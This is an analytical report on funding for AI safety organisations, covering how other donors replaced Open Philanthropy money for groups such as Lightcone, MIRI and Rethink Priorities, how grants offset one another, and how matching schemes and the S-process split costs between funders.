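Lightcone's replacement rate depends on how one measures the loss. The $2.1 million from its first public fundraiser replaced 142 percent of Open Philanthropy's last yearly amount, if all of it was new money. It was 70 percent of what Lightcone said it needed, and the organization's spending in 2025 was 39 percent of its earlier $8 million (own calculations). The 142 percent figure overstates how much of the loss donors replaced, because they also had to make up for FTX's money and half of SFF's. The 39 percent figure understates it, because the earlier spending included a one-time renovation.

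Lightcone's funding became less secure in a way the figures don't show. Open Philanthropy committed money for two years at a time. Since that funding ended, Lightcone has come close enough to closing that it published a shutdown threshold two winters in a row.

### The end of Lightspeed Grants

Lightspeed Grants, Lightcone's grant program, may have been a more important loss than anything in Lightcone's own budget. It made awards in 2023, mostly with Tallinn's money. Habryka said its main purpose was to attract funders beyond Tallinn by giving them an easy way to distribute money. He stopped working on it in substantial part because Open Philanthropy had stopped funding everything at Lightcone except LessWrong.

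If that is right, a decision by the largest funder helped end a project meant to make the field less dependent on that funder. Lightcone wanted Open Philanthropy to pay for software development and operations, and had not asked for money to give away.

Another forum user found the complaint odd. To this user, it seemed natural for Tallinn to pay for the grantmaking infrastructure, since he already wanted to make large donations, and better for independence if Open Philanthropy stayed out. Habryka conceded that it wasn't crazy for Open Philanthropy to think Tallinn was better placed to pay. He said years of discouragement had a larger effect, mostly through casual conversations with Open Philanthropy's staff and people close to them. The last funding request had left him with a strong sense that they considered both SFF and Lightspeed a waste of time.

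This is one side's memory of private conversations, and Open Philanthropy's staff don't seem to have given their version. But Moskovitz didn't dispute it. He said he was sorry if Open Philanthropy had discouraged such work, and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the time lost. He explained that when FTX arrived, he had thought the field was finally getting several large funders.

Lightcone had another reason to neglect work on funding systems. Habryka felt uncomfortable applying for money from a program that Lightcone ran, so every improvement to the field's funding system reduced the number of places Lightcone could apply. Lightcone did little of this work in 2025, which he again blamed on a lack of money to build the systems.

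The idea came back as Lightcone Commons in July 2026, about three years after Lightspeed's round, with Tallinn, Moskovitz and several other funders. A modest operating grant in 2023 might not have brought the Commons forward by the full three years, because many AI fortunes grew enormously in between and an earlier platform might have attracted few funders. Still, even a one-year delay would have been a significant loss. The Commons expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round, more than 100 times the exit grant that ended Open Philanthropy's support for this side of Lightcone's work (own calculation).

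### Rethink Priorities

Rethink Priorities, a research organization that works on animal welfare and several other causes, lost support in more than one of the areas that Good Ventures left. Over the previous 18 months, Good Ventures had funded much of Rethink Priorities' work on invertebrates and wild animals, including studies of shrimp and farmed insects.

A few months after the announcement, someone at Rethink Priorities described the organization's funding on the Effective Altruism Forum. The Navigation Fund, McCaleb's foundation, had promised to sustain the insect work through 2026, but the other invertebrate projects and the wild animal work had no secure funding. The writer estimated that Rethink Priorities had also missed out on significant money for its digital minds work, and had raised some replacement funding but no long-term commitments. The post gave no amounts, so outsiders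 cannot calculate how much of the lost funding was replaced.

The digital-minds loss is unusual because it was mainly money that Rethink Priorities might otherwise have expected. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore a program in the area, but Good Ventures said no. Grant records can't show that kind of loss, because there was no large grant before or after the announcement.

The insect work was easier to rescue, probably because it was a defined set of projects with results that a new funder could read. McCaleb's foundation also already existed and had staff. But the $20 million a year that the same foundation announced for AI safety never seems to have arrived, so its rescue of the insect portfolio is little evidence of what it would do for an AI organization.

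### MIRI and Apart Research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organizations, received a two-year, $7.7 million grant from Open Philanthropy in 2020 and has no known grant from it since. In 2024 Habryka listed MIRI among the groups that could no longer get Open Philanthropy funding. There is no public record of a refusal, and MIRI may not have applied.

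In late 2025 MIRI held a public fundraiser and fell well short of its $6 million target. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 people and institutions gave, and 195 of them were new donors, who supplied 38 percent of the money. MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 raising more. But in January 2026 a donor offered $2.9 million to complete the target, and shortly afterwards Moskovitz gave $10 million.

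Judging by the $2.9 million, the fundraiser itself had brought in about $3.1 million. Excluding Moskovitz's money, MIRI raised about $6 million, or 156 percent of the $3.85 million a year Open Philanthropy used to give it. But much of that came from people who had given before. If only the fundraiser's new donors count, the replacement rate falls to 31 percent (own calculations). The true figure is somewhere in between, and would be just over 100 percent if the $2.9 million also came from a new donor.

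Including Moskovitz's gift, the total is about $16 million, of which he supplied 63 percent (own calculation). Other donors gave a respectable amount, but the gift that transformed MIRI's finances came from the fortune behind Open Philanthropy, by a different route. MIRI is therefore a weak example of what other donors can do, and it did not become independent of Moskovitz's money.

The delay is also hard to measure. If the 2020 grant ran for its full two years, about four years passed between its end and the large gifts of 2026. MIRI survived that period, so it must have had savings or other income, and not all of that time was an unfilled gap.

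Apart Research, which trains people in many countries to do AI safety research, said in its 2025 appeal on Manifund that its funding would end in June. The listing doesn't identify the departing funder, so it is unclear whether it was Open Philanthropy. The appeal raised $135,000, including $115,000 from four regrantors. One of them, the AI researcher Richard Ngo, gave $100,000. The regrantors acted within the month, much faster than anyone did for Lightcone or Rethink Priorities.

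Gavin Leech, who gave $5,000, compared Apart with four other groups that bring newcomers into the field and noted that three of them also struggle to get institutional funding. Regrantors can evidently move quickly for such groups, but Manifund's whole regranting budget for that cycle was $2.1 million, enough for gifts of this size to about 18 organizations if it had funded nothing else (own calculation).

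The prediction-market company Manifold, the funder Manifund and their conference, Manifest, had never received money from Open Philanthropy as of 2024, according to one of the people behind them. This person guessed that Open Philanthropy had at first found them too hard to understand, and later too risky because of the conference's choice of speakers. All three found enough money elsewhere to operate. But anyone who tried something similar and failed would not have been in the discussion, so these three may not be representative.

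### Muehlhauser's reply

In late 2024 Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance and policy, wrote that Open Philanthropy turns down the vast majority of what it considers, and that people can't infer the reason from a refusal alone. Open Philanthropy may think a project is good but better suited to another funder, or it may have other priorities that quarter. He said that most of the guesses he had heard about particular refusals were wrong.

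This is a fair warning against reading too much into gaps in a grant list. It applies less to Lightcone, because the final payment, Rose's account and Moskovitz's comments all support the same conclusion.

Muehlhauser also said that his colleagues advised more than 20 other philanthropists on catastrophic risks. In the previous year they had helped move tens of millions of dollars from those donors, some of it to organizations Good Ventures had recently stopped funding. The donors declined most of the recommendations, but the recommended organizations often got funded anyway because several donors heard about each one.

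He didn't name the organizations, so their replacement rates are unknown. If the claim is right, some of the best replacements never became public, because Open Philanthropy privately found another donor and the grantee didn't need to make a public appeal. The public cases would then look worse than the average case. Open Philanthropy would also still have been choosing which grantees got replacement funding, even though it could no longer fund them itself.

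Habryka doubted that this made much difference. He estimated that Good Ventures still supplied 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, and offered to bet that the share was at least 90 percent. Muehlhauser said this wasn't true, especially for his own team. Open Philanthropy later reported more than $100 million from other donors in 2024. If Good Ventures gave $600 million, as Habryka estimated, other donors supplied at least 14 percent of the total (own calculation), so 95 percent looks too high. But Habryka wanted to leave out gifts that the other donors would have made anyway, and nobody has published a figure for those.

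Muehlhauser and Habryka also disagreed about AI policy groups on the political right. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some of this work. He said this hardly mattered because other donors had millions available, perhaps tens of millions, and his team had spent years looking for enough good groups to receive that money. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy didn't know most of the people who could do such work well. He knew of one or two projects that had found funding, and thought Open Philanthropy had on balance slightly hindered them.

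Both could be correct. A team that looks for applicants for years and finds few may be facing a real shortage, or capable people may have concluded long ago that there was no point in applying. Good Ventures' partial return to this area in October 2025 should help distinguish the two explanations. If many strong groups appear within a year or two, the earlier policy probably caused at least part of the shortage.

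Another critic, who disagreed with Habryka about much else, said that Open Philanthropy had tried to block or restrain several efforts to explain AI risks directly to policymakers. The critic added that the problem had since eased, partly because advocacy projects found other funding. The critic named no groups or amounts, so this is weak evidence that other funders replaced Open Philanthropy, but it suggests that advocacy didn't depend entirely on Open Philanthropy's approval.

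### Whether other donors were free to act

Moskovitz told his critics that others were free to fund the work he was leaving, and said several times that he wanted them to. He argued that his apparent power over the field came from the lack of other donors, not from any formal control, and that people were blaming him even for things he didn't do. He offered to leave Open Philanthropy's board if that would help it work with others. He also thought the more unusual grants had made effective altruism less attractive to other funders, which would mean dropping them might bring in new donors.

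Habryka believed the effect ran the other way. He argued that Tallinn, Buterin and McCaleb had become interested in AI risk partly through places such as LessWrong, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Open Philanthropy had helped fund these at various times. In his view, if it let them decline, fewer wealthy people would discover the subject. Moskovitz found it counterintuitive that these donors wouldn't have been involved without Open Philanthropy. Neither had a way to settle the question.

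The donors' behavior gives some support to Moskovitz's view. Buterin and McCaleb gave to Lightcone in 2023, McCaleb's foundation took over the insect work, and hundreds of people gave to MIRI, all without needing Good Ventures' permission. Several large new donors have also appeared since 2024, whereas new donors should have become scarcer if Habryka's theory were the main explanation. But the boom in AI wealth could easily hide a smaller effect in the direction he feared.

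Habryka's case is stronger where it concerns institutions. A donor who wants to replace Good Ventures needs someone to find and check projects, which Lightspeed was meant to do. Donors could still give without Lightspeed, but its loss made giving harder. But Tallinn could have paid its running costs and apparently chose not to, so Open Philanthropy isn't solely responsible.

The organizations that Good Ventures stopped funding also had to compete for the same few donors. One forum user compared the exits with mass layoffs, where US law requires more notice because many people will be looking for similar jobs at once. Two prominent AI safety organizations, the Alignment Research Center and the evaluator METR, added to the competition because they had avoided Open Philanthropy's money over conflicts of interest. According to Habryka, they had received a very large part of what other donors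 gave, which left less for organizations that couldn't get Open Philanthropy's money.

One proposal was for Good Ventures to give a large sum to an independent grantmaker and have no say over its choices, so that Moskovitz would not be responsible for them. Moskovitz said that he had once suggested this himself, but that his staff had told him, correctly, that critics would still hold him responsible. This had already happened in San Francisco, where people blamed him for supporting the district attorney Chesa Boudin, although the only connection was a 2019 grant, for unrelated work, to a group that later backed Boudin. He left open returning to the idea if real plurality proved impossible, and his 2026 gifts through SFF and Lightcone Commons are a partial step toward it.

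Other donors were free to step in and several did, but they were slow and gave much less. The exits removed up to $30 million a year in funding, while the largest replacement gifts traceable to anyone other than Moskovitz are $2.9 million to MIRI and two gifts of $1 million to Lightcone.

### Replacement rates

The rates in the table are this report's own calculations, and the delays are approximate. "Unknown" means no published figure exists, not that the rate is zero.

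| Case | Money lost | Who replaced it | Delay | Replacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone, first public fundraiser | $1.48m a year from Open Philanthropy, as well as FTX's money and half of SFF's | Mostly individuals | Half a year | 142% of Open Philanthropy's last yearly amount; 70% of the $3m target |
| Lightcone, 2026 | Still no Open Philanthropy money | Individuals, Manifund's regrantors, SFF's match | None known | At least 79% of the $2m it needed |
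| Lightspeed Grants | Unknown operating costs | Nobody; Lightcone Commons later took up the idea | Three years | 0% until 2026 |
| Rethink Priorities, insects | Unknown | The Navigation Fund, through 2026 | A few months | Unknown, possibly near 100% |
| Rethink Priorities, other invertebrates and wild animals | Unknown | No secure funder at the last report | Unknown | Unknown |
| Rethink Priorities, digital minds | Expected money, amount unknown | Unnamed donors, short-term; Good Ventures reopened the area in October 2025 | A few months for the first money | Unknown |
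| MIRI, without Moskovitz | $3.85m a year, if Open Philanthropy did decline to renew | About 350 donors and one gift of $2.9m | Up to four years | 31–156% |
| MIRI, with Moskovitz | The same | The same donors and $10m from Moskovitz | Up to four years | Up to 416%, mostly from the original fortune |
| Apart Research | Unknown, from an unnamed funder | Manifund's regrantors and other donors, $135,000 | Under a month | Unknown |
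| Right-of-center AI policy groups | Unknown | Donors whom Open Philanthropy advises | Unknown | Unknown and disputed |
| Organizations that closed or never started | Unknown | Nobody | Permanent | 0%, number unknown |

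## How one funder's offer changes another's

A second funder's grant can leave an organization with no more money than it would otherwise have had, because the first funder may respond by giving less. Grant databases list what each funder paid but not what it had planned to pay, so readers can't tell from them whether the second grant added to the organization's budget or replaced money from the first funder. The public evidence on this offsetting in AI safety comes mainly from a few grantees who have described their own negotiations.

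### The $200,000 case

In late 2022 and early 2023, while an AI safety project was discussing a grant with Open Philanthropy, it received $200,000 through Speculation Grants, the quick funding program of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Open Philanthropy then agreed to fund the lower of the project's budget scenarios, minus the $200,000.

The case became public through a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who had heard about it secondhand and got the order of events wrong. The commenter wrote that Open Philanthropy had promised a grant before learning of SFF's money, then cut it by the same amount. After hearing from a person involved in the project, the commenter posted a correction and apologized. Open Philanthropy had promised nothing before SFF's money arrived.

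The person involved, who stayed anonymous, still found the outcome "pretty off". Open Philanthropy had let SFF's money replace its own without talking to SFF. This left Open Philanthropy with $200,000 to spend on its other priorities, while SFF got nothing extra for its own. The person also regretted not pushing back, because Open Philanthropy's grant was for one program and SFF hadn't restricted all of its money to it. The project never made this clear, and some of the $200,000 could otherwise have paid for different work.

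An Open Philanthropy employee who replied before the correction couldn't identify the project and asked for details, but agreed that it's not good to offset another grantmaker's money in full after agreeing to fund something. The employee didn't say what Open Philanthropy considers fair while it is still negotiating, which was the project's actual situation.

The table shows what SFF's grant achieved under three assumptions. The figures are this report's calculations. *L* is the lower budget, whose size is not public.

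| Offsetting | Open Philanthropy pays | Project's total | Added by SFF's grant | Freed for Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full (what happened) | *L* − $200,000 | *L* | $0 | $200,000 |
| Half | *L* − $100,000 | *L* + $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| None | *L* | *L* + $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 |

All three rows assume that Open Philanthropy would have paid for the lower budget in full if SFF had given nothing. If Open Philanthropy would have chosen a higher budget, SFF's grant may have left the project with less money. If it would have paid less than *L*, SFF's grant gave the project more money.

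The table doesn't show that SFF's money gave the project a second funder, even though it didn't increase the project's total income. For example, if the lower budget was $1 million and the project had no other income, Open Philanthropy's share of its funding fell from 100 to 80 percent (own calculation).

### Neel Nanda's grant

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, replied that something similar had happened to him and that he thought it "extremely reasonable". Open Philanthropy had approved a grant for him, another grantmaker gave him a smaller amount in the meantime, and Open Philanthropy paid the difference.

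But his circumstances were different. The money was for his salary over a fixed period of research, after a grant from FTX had fallen through. He wouldn't have worked any longer for more money, so the reduction didn't affect the research. The original commenter accepted that it was reasonable in his case. The other grantmaker may still have lost something, since its money in effect paid for whatever Open Philanthropy did with the savings. Nanda hadn't told that grantmaker about the second grant and later thought that perhaps he should have, out of courtesy.

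Nanda suggested two reasons why a funder might reduce its grant if another funder joins. It may want to pay only its fair share, and offering the full amount and lowering it later is faster than waiting for every other funder to decide. Or it may think that a project is good with $100,000 but would grow too fast with $200,000. Nanda said that several AI safety projects he knew of had grown too fast.

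He also saw that if funders reduce their grants by every dollar of other funding a grantee reports, grantees have a reason to hide that funding, and other grantmakers have a reason to avoid anything Open Philanthropy might support.

These are only two cases, both described by people who had noticed the deduction. Nobody has published an estimate of how often Open Philanthropy or any other AI safety funder offsets grants.

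### Habryka's halfway rule

In the same discussion, Oliver Habryka described the rule he had followed as an evaluator for SFF and Lightspeed Grants. It applies when two funders give away equal amounts each year but want an organization to have different totals. Each funder pays half the total it wants, so the organization gets the average of the two totals.

If one funder wants a total of $1 million and the other wants $1.2 million, they pay $500,000 and $600,000, and the organization gets $1.1 million. The rule also covers a funder who arrives late. Suppose the first has already given its full $1 million and the second then adds $200,000. The first may take back $100,000, which again brings the total to $1.1 million. This is the same as half offsetting in the table above. The first funder has then paid $900,000 and the second only $200,000 (own calculations), so agreeing on the total still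 leaves open how to split it.

Habryka thought that funders should usually leave promised money alone, and that full offsetting was quite bad because it makes fundraising so frustrating. Nanda thought Habryka's partial version was probably better than full offsetting. Neither said how offsetting should work when one funder is ten times as large as the other, as is roughly the case with Open Philanthropy and SFF.

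### Why donors wait for one another

Holden Karnofsky had written about the general problem in December 2014, when he was helping Good Ventures decide how much to give to global health charities. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* presents his example of two donors, Alice and Bob, each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap alone. If Alice learns that Bob plans to pay, she can spend her money elsewhere, and Bob can do the same if he learns that she plans to pay. Both therefore have a reason to hide their plans and wait.

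To see how strong this reason is, suppose the gap is $100,000 and Alice thinks a dollar spent on her second choice does 60 percent as much good as a dollar spent on the charity. She gives no weight to Bob's second choice. The values below are in thousands of dollars' worth of giving to the charity (own calculations).

| Outcome | Value to Alice |
|---|---|
| Bob pays for everything | 160 |
| Each pays half | 130 |
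| Alice pays for everything | 100 |
| Both wait too long and nobody pays | 60 |

If Alice waits and Bob pays with probability *p*, waiting is worth 60 + 100*p* to her. This is better than paying the full cost herself if *p* is above 40 percent, and better than splitting the cost if *p* is above 70 percent. If her second choice were 90 percent as good as the charity, those thresholds would fall to 10 and 55 percent (own calculations). Waiting is therefore most tempting for a funder with many other options of nearly the same quality, such as a large foundation considering a grant close to its funding bar.

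Karnofsky's answer was for Alice and Bob to be honest and pay half each. Michelle Hutchinson pointed out in a comment that this is ideal only if they trust their own judgment more than each other's. If Alice agreed with Bob about the next-best charity, she wouldn't mind which of them paid for the first one. Similarly, in the $200,000 case, SFF lost out only to the extent that its evaluators thought less of Open Philanthropy's other grants than of their own.

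GiveWell had just faced this dilemma in practice. A donor privately told it that they planned to give $1 million to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, a deworming charity. GiveWell thought the charity should raise at most $6.3 million, while the donor would have gone up to $8.3 million. If GiveWell counted the gift toward its target, the charity would end up with $6.3 million and the gift would add nothing. If the donor had kept quiet until the end of the season, the charity would have received $7.3 million. GiveWell raised its target to $6.8 million, the midpoint between these totals, so the gift added $500,000. The donor agreed to this, another case of half offsetting.

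Later that month, GiveWell offered the same terms to anyone who disagreed with its targets and emailed to say so. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma” – part II* also gives a useful test of when offsetting is acceptable. GiveWell was reluctant to offset a gift when the donor had different priorities, but much less reluctant when the charity couldn't productively use more money. Nanda's grant passes that test easily. The $200,000 case probably doesn't, because the project had also proposed a larger budget.

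### Splitting by fixed shares

A year later, Good Ventures could afford to fill every gap at GiveWell's recommended charities. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compares three ways Good Ventures could respond to smaller donors. Under "funging", it would wait and fill whatever gap the others left. Under matching, it would give a dollar for each of theirs. Under splitting, it would commit in advance to a fair share of the gap, whatever anyone else did. If the other donors gave an extra $100,000, the charity would gain nothing under funging, $200,000 under matching and $100,000 under splitting (own calculations).

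GiveWell chose splitting. Good Ventures would fund all of the most important gaps, which came to $24.9 million, and aim to fund half of the other gaps that seemed suitable for individual donors, for a total of about $44.4 million. GiveWell picked 50 percent largely because it didn't want to base the share on a forecast of what individuals would give, since that would have reintroduced offsetting in another form.

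Good Ventures deliberately left some good work unfunded. *How should large donors coordinate with small donors* quotes the reasoning behind this. Good Ventures' dollars would have done slightly more good at the top charities than where they went, but they would have pushed out smaller donors, whose dollars would then have done less good. The funders guessed that this loss would be larger than the gain. Whether it would be depends on where the smaller donors would have given instead. In AI safety, a donor who finds that Coefficient Giving has filled a gap may move to a neglected project that turns out to be just as good, in which case the argument for holding back is weak.

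In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, Hoffman objected that there was no need to treat other donors as opponents when they hadn't started to exploit Good Ventures. He also argued that a fair share should take account of how much larger Good Ventures was. If Coefficient Giving and SFF split a $1 million budget in proportion to their 2025 totals of $351 million and $34.3 million, Coefficient Giving would pay about $911,000 and SFF about $89,000 (own calculation). Under a 50 percent rule, SFF would pay $500,000, more than five times as much.

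Splitting also works less well when the same gap comes up again. Someone who consulted for GiveWell pointed out that a large donor who fills half of the gap every year will gradually offset earlier gifts. Suppose a small donor gives $100 and all unmet needs carry over. The next year's gap is $100 smaller, so the large donor gives $50 less that year, $25 less the year after, and $12.50 less the year after that. After three years, the gift has added only $12.50 to total funding.

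In practice, some unmet needs disappear, because a project closes or a candidate takes another job. If a fraction *d* of them disappears each year, the part of the gift that is never offset is:

lasting share = 2*d* ÷ (1 + *d*)

If *d* is 10 percent, $18 of the $100 lasts, and if *d* is 50 percent, $67 lasts. A donor who saves a project that was about to close is therefore fairly safe from this kind of offsetting, but a donor who pays for part of an established organization's long-standing expansion plan is much less safe.

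In May 2016, Karnofsky discussed these options with the economist S. Nageeb Ali. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016* (2016), Ali hadn't come across splitting before but considered it defensible, because the large funder moves first and everyone else can respond to a known amount. He expected donors under full offsetting to take a few years to notice that their gifts made no difference, and then to give less.

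The conversation also produced a compromise. Good Ventures could pay half of a gap, wait for other donors and then fill half of what remained. On a $1 million gap, each outside dollar would add 50 cents. Or it could pay half and promise that every charity would reach at least 80 percent of its target. The first $300,000 from other donors would then add nothing, and every dollar after that would add a full dollar (own calculations). The second version protects charities better, but a donor can't know in advance whether a gift will add to the charity's total.

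Good Ventures dropped the 50 percent rule in 2016 and began setting a budget for the top charities that didn't depend on the size of their funding gaps. But Open Philanthropy repeated that year that it didn't want to be known for closing every good funding gap it saw, because other donors might learn to avoid the causes it supported. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published a comparable rule for AI safety grants.

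### When one donor's dollar brings in another

Some AI safety organizations refuse to take most of their money from one source, so one funder's grant can increase another's instead of offsetting it. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, which Coefficient Giving published in October 2025 under its old name, Open Philanthropy, explains that many of Coefficient's top grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from a single funder such as Good Ventures. A dollar from someone else can then "unlock" about a dollar from Good Ventures.

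If an organization accepts at most a share *t* of its income from Good Ventures, and other donors give *o*, the most it can take is:

maximum from Good Ventures = *o* × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

Suppose Larkfield, the invented organization that tests AI models, limits Good Ventures' share of its budget to 50 percent and has $400,000 from other donors. It can accept only $400,000 from Good Ventures, even if Good Ventures is willing to give $1.6 million. If a new donor gives $200,000, Larkfield can accept another $200,000 from Good Ventures, and its budget rises from $800,000 to $1.2 million. For each additional dollar from other donors, Larkfield could accept only 67 cents more from Good Ventures with a 40 percent limit, and $1.50 more with a 60 percent limit (own calculations).

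The effect stops once Larkfield has all the money Good Ventures wants to give it. The effect also doesn't occur for organizations without such a limit, and several large grantees evidently have none. Coefficient Giving was the sole starting funder of Resolution, and may have provided as much as 96 percent of FAR.AI's 2025 commitments. Coefficient Giving hasn't disclosed which grantees have limits or how many do.

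If Good Ventures would otherwise have spent an unlocked dollar on another AI safety grant, unlocking it adds no new money to the field. Suppose a dollar at Larkfield does *k* times as much good as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety dollar. The new donor's dollar is worth *k*, but the unlocked dollar adds only *k* − 1 because Good Ventures gives up its alternative. Together they are worth 2*k* − 1. If Larkfield is only as good as the alternative, *k* is 1 and the unlocked dollar adds nothing.

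Coefficient Giving estimates that it can usually offer outside funders opportunities that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety spending. If unlocking were the only reason for this estimate, *k* would have to be between 1.5 and 3 (own calculation). That's not implausible, but Coefficient Giving has other reasons, including good projects that Good Ventures chooses not to fund.

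It also argues that money is less interchangeable in policy work. A right-of-center group benefits from donors who are recognizably right of center, and a group that works on European policy benefits from European donors. A new donor may help such a group even if Good Ventures cuts its own grant by as much as the new donor gives.

### Formal matches

Open Philanthropy has occasionally made this effect explicit by matching outside gifts one for one, as it did for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. In 2023, it offered a more generous match, with a different aim, to the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund. Until then, it had supplied much of both funds' budgets and paid for all of EA Funds' operations. The chairs of both funds also worked at Open Philanthropy.

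In August 2023, EA Funds announced that both chairs would step down and that Open Philanthropy would replace its fixed grant with a match. For six months, it would give $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million per fund. Claire Zabel, a senior program officer at Open Philanthropy, wrote that the purpose was to make the funds less dependent on Open Philanthropy's view of them. The size of its contribution would depend on whether other people had looked at the funds and thought they deserved money.

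The match was meant to diversify judgment, but it diversified the sources of money much less. A fund that claimed the full $3.5 million needed only $1.75 million from others, so two-thirds of the total came from Open Philanthropy (own calculation). Open Philanthropy didn't match gifts from anyone who gave the two funds a combined total of more than $5 million a year, or who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field, because it didn't want the funds to become more dependent on existing major donors.

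By 21 December, the Long-Term Future Fund had used up its match, which implies at least $1.75 million in eligible donations in about four months. The forecast for the full six months was $720,000. The EA Infrastructure Fund had reached only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million match. If the $1.3 million is Open Philanthropy's share, donors had given about $650,000, also more than the six-month forecast of $402,000 (own calculations). The match may have encouraged donors, but EA Funds was also publishing fundraising appeals at the time.

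A donor's influence on the match differed between the two funds. Because the Long-Term Future Fund reached its limit, without a typical donor's gift others would probably have claimed the same $3.5 million a little later. A gift to the EA Infrastructure Fund brought in Open Philanthropy money that the fund would otherwise have missed. But Zabel wrote that this money would probably have gone to other grantmaking in the same part of Open Philanthropy, so a $1 gift moved $2 between projects and added only $1 to the field.

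One forum user suspected that the match was a large exit grant, since Open Philanthropy seemed to want to fund EA Funds less in future. Zabel's explanation doesn't rule this out. She wrote that people shouldn't necessarily take the match as a strong endorsement, and EA Funds noted that any later match might well have a lower rate. The Long-Term Future Fund's giving collapsed in 2025, so it doesn't appear to have gained a lasting replacement for Open Philanthropy through the match. Its managers' lack of time may have contributed to the collapse as much as a lack of donors.

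The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) matching pledges have some of the same ambiguity. According to SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, they are partly meant to create a predictable and cooperative relationship with other donors and to defer somewhat to those donors on how much a grantee should get. If a grantee doesn't raise enough, the unclaimed money goes back to Jaan Tallinn, so the match is real for someone deciding whether to give. But in a discussion of the pledge to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one commenter guessed that SFF would have given MIRI only a little less if MIRI hadn't asked for a match. If so, the pledge mostly put a condition on money that MIRI would have received anyway.

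### How the S-process splits a bill

Two funders can avoid much of this guesswork by deciding together. The S-process lets them do this through a rule for sharing costs. In the version *Lightcone Commons* uses, each funder ranks the projects it would fund if it were the only funder, and those who want the same project split its cost in proportion to their budgets.

Suppose one funder has $10 million and would give a project $100,000, while another has $5 million and would give it $150,000. The first funder's budget is twice the second's.

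| Step | Funder with $10m | Funder with $5m | Project receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $100,000, which both want to pay | $66,667 | $33,333 | $100,000 |
| Next $50,000, which only the second wants to pay | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Total | $66,667 | $83,333 | $150,000 |

The project gets the higher of the two amounts. Habryka's halfway rule would give it only the average, $125,000, if the budgets were equal. Each funder also pays less than it would have alone. The larger one saves $33,333 and the smaller one saves $66,667, and the software moves this money to the next projects on their lists.

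The funders are still offsetting each other. Without the larger funder, the smaller one would have paid the whole $150,000, so the larger funder's $66,667 adds nothing to this project and instead frees that amount for the smaller funder's other priorities. Without the smaller funder, the project would have received $100,000, so the smaller funder's $83,333 adds $50,000 to the project and frees $33,333 for the larger one (own calculations). But both funders save money and can see how much before they agree. In the $200,000 case, only Open Philanthropy saved anything, and SFF had no part in the decision.

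The rule mostly removes the advantage of waiting. When one funder changes its budget or its list, all the others can respond, and the round ends only when everyone has approved the final amounts. This means a funder that moves last can't take the others by surprise. Any funder can withdraw before the round ends. After it ends, each funder must pay within two months or lose the right to take part again.

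A funder can still gain by understating its interest. If the larger funder leaves the project off its list, the smaller one covers the full $150,000, and the larger one keeps its $66,667 without costing the project anything. An earlier version of the S-process made this incentive even stronger. An evaluator in a $9.6 million SFF round wrote that the software let evaluators take turns giving $1,000 to whatever they valued most. If two evaluators liked the same project, the one who ranked it higher paid for it first, and the other could spend on something else. The evaluator wrote that there were many chances to act strategically but that everyone tried hard not to use them.

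Proportional splitting makes the order of the lists matter less, but it still relies on the lists being honest. Lightcone Commons shows each evaluator's list to the other participants by default, so they may notice if a funder regularly leaves popular projects to others.

The platform also deliberately uses full offsetting in one situation. Some people have a budget for making urgent grants on their own. If one of them gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards it $50,000, the first $10,000 of the award goes back into that person's budget. The project still receives $50,000 in all but gets $10,000 of it months earlier, and nobody loses because everyone knows the terms in advance.

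Conditional offers bring back some of the uncertainty. Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round if other funders also gave $10 million. A gift that takes the others' total past that threshold brings in his whole $10 million, while a gift made when the total is well above or below it brings in nothing. Habryka has dropped SFF's special treatment of matching pledges and doesn't expect many applicants to ask for them. One reader had pointed out that it would be odd for a grantee to use Coefficient Giving's money to claim a match from Moskovitz's personal giving, since Coefficient Giving's money also comes largely from Moskovitz.

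### Funders outside the round

These rules don't bind a funder outside the round. Suppose Coefficient Giving plans to give the same project $400,000, learns that the round has awarded the project $150,000, and pays $250,000 instead. The project receives the same $400,000 it would have received without the round, and the round's funders have freed $150,000 for Coefficient Giving (own calculation). Rounds have announced dates, so an outside funder can wait for the results.

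Conversely, a funder in the round may leave a project off the list because they expect Coefficient Giving to support it. If Coefficient Giving then declines, the project has to wait about three months for the next round. Rolling applications and urgent grants shorten the delay, but funders still don't know what Coefficient Giving will do.

A large outside funder could reduce the uncertainty by announcing its amount before the round closes and keeping to it, as Good Ventures did for GiveWell's charities in 2014. It could also join Lightcone Commons, which lets a foundation keep its own staff and procedures, bring in applications it is already considering, and share the cost of any that other funders like. Coefficient Giving wasn't on the July list of participants, although Moskovitz was. If Coefficient Giving deducts the round's awards from its own grants, part of that deduction will offset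 money that Moskovitz had chosen to give through somebody else.

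## Whether funders follow one another's judgments

A grant can also change what other funders think of a project. Donors may give to an organization with little further checking if they hear that Coefficient Giving has investigated it, and may never look at it if they hear that Coefficient Giving turned it down. If many funders behave this way, the field has fewer independent judges than funders, even where the money comes from different sources.

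### Three reasons for choosing the same grantee

Suppose Coefficient Giving and a smaller funder both support Larkfield, the invented organization that tests AI models. The smaller funder may have deferred to Coefficient Giving. Or both may have decided separately but used the same information, such as an application or an adviser's opinion. Or they may have agreed independently, because Larkfield is good and most competent funders would notice.

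The difference matters most for good projects that somebody misjudges. Say that each funder wrongly turns down a share *e* of good projects, and that the smaller one copies the larger one's decision with probability *d* and otherwise decides independently. The share of good projects that both turn down is:

missed by both = *d* × *e* + (1 − *d*) × *e*²

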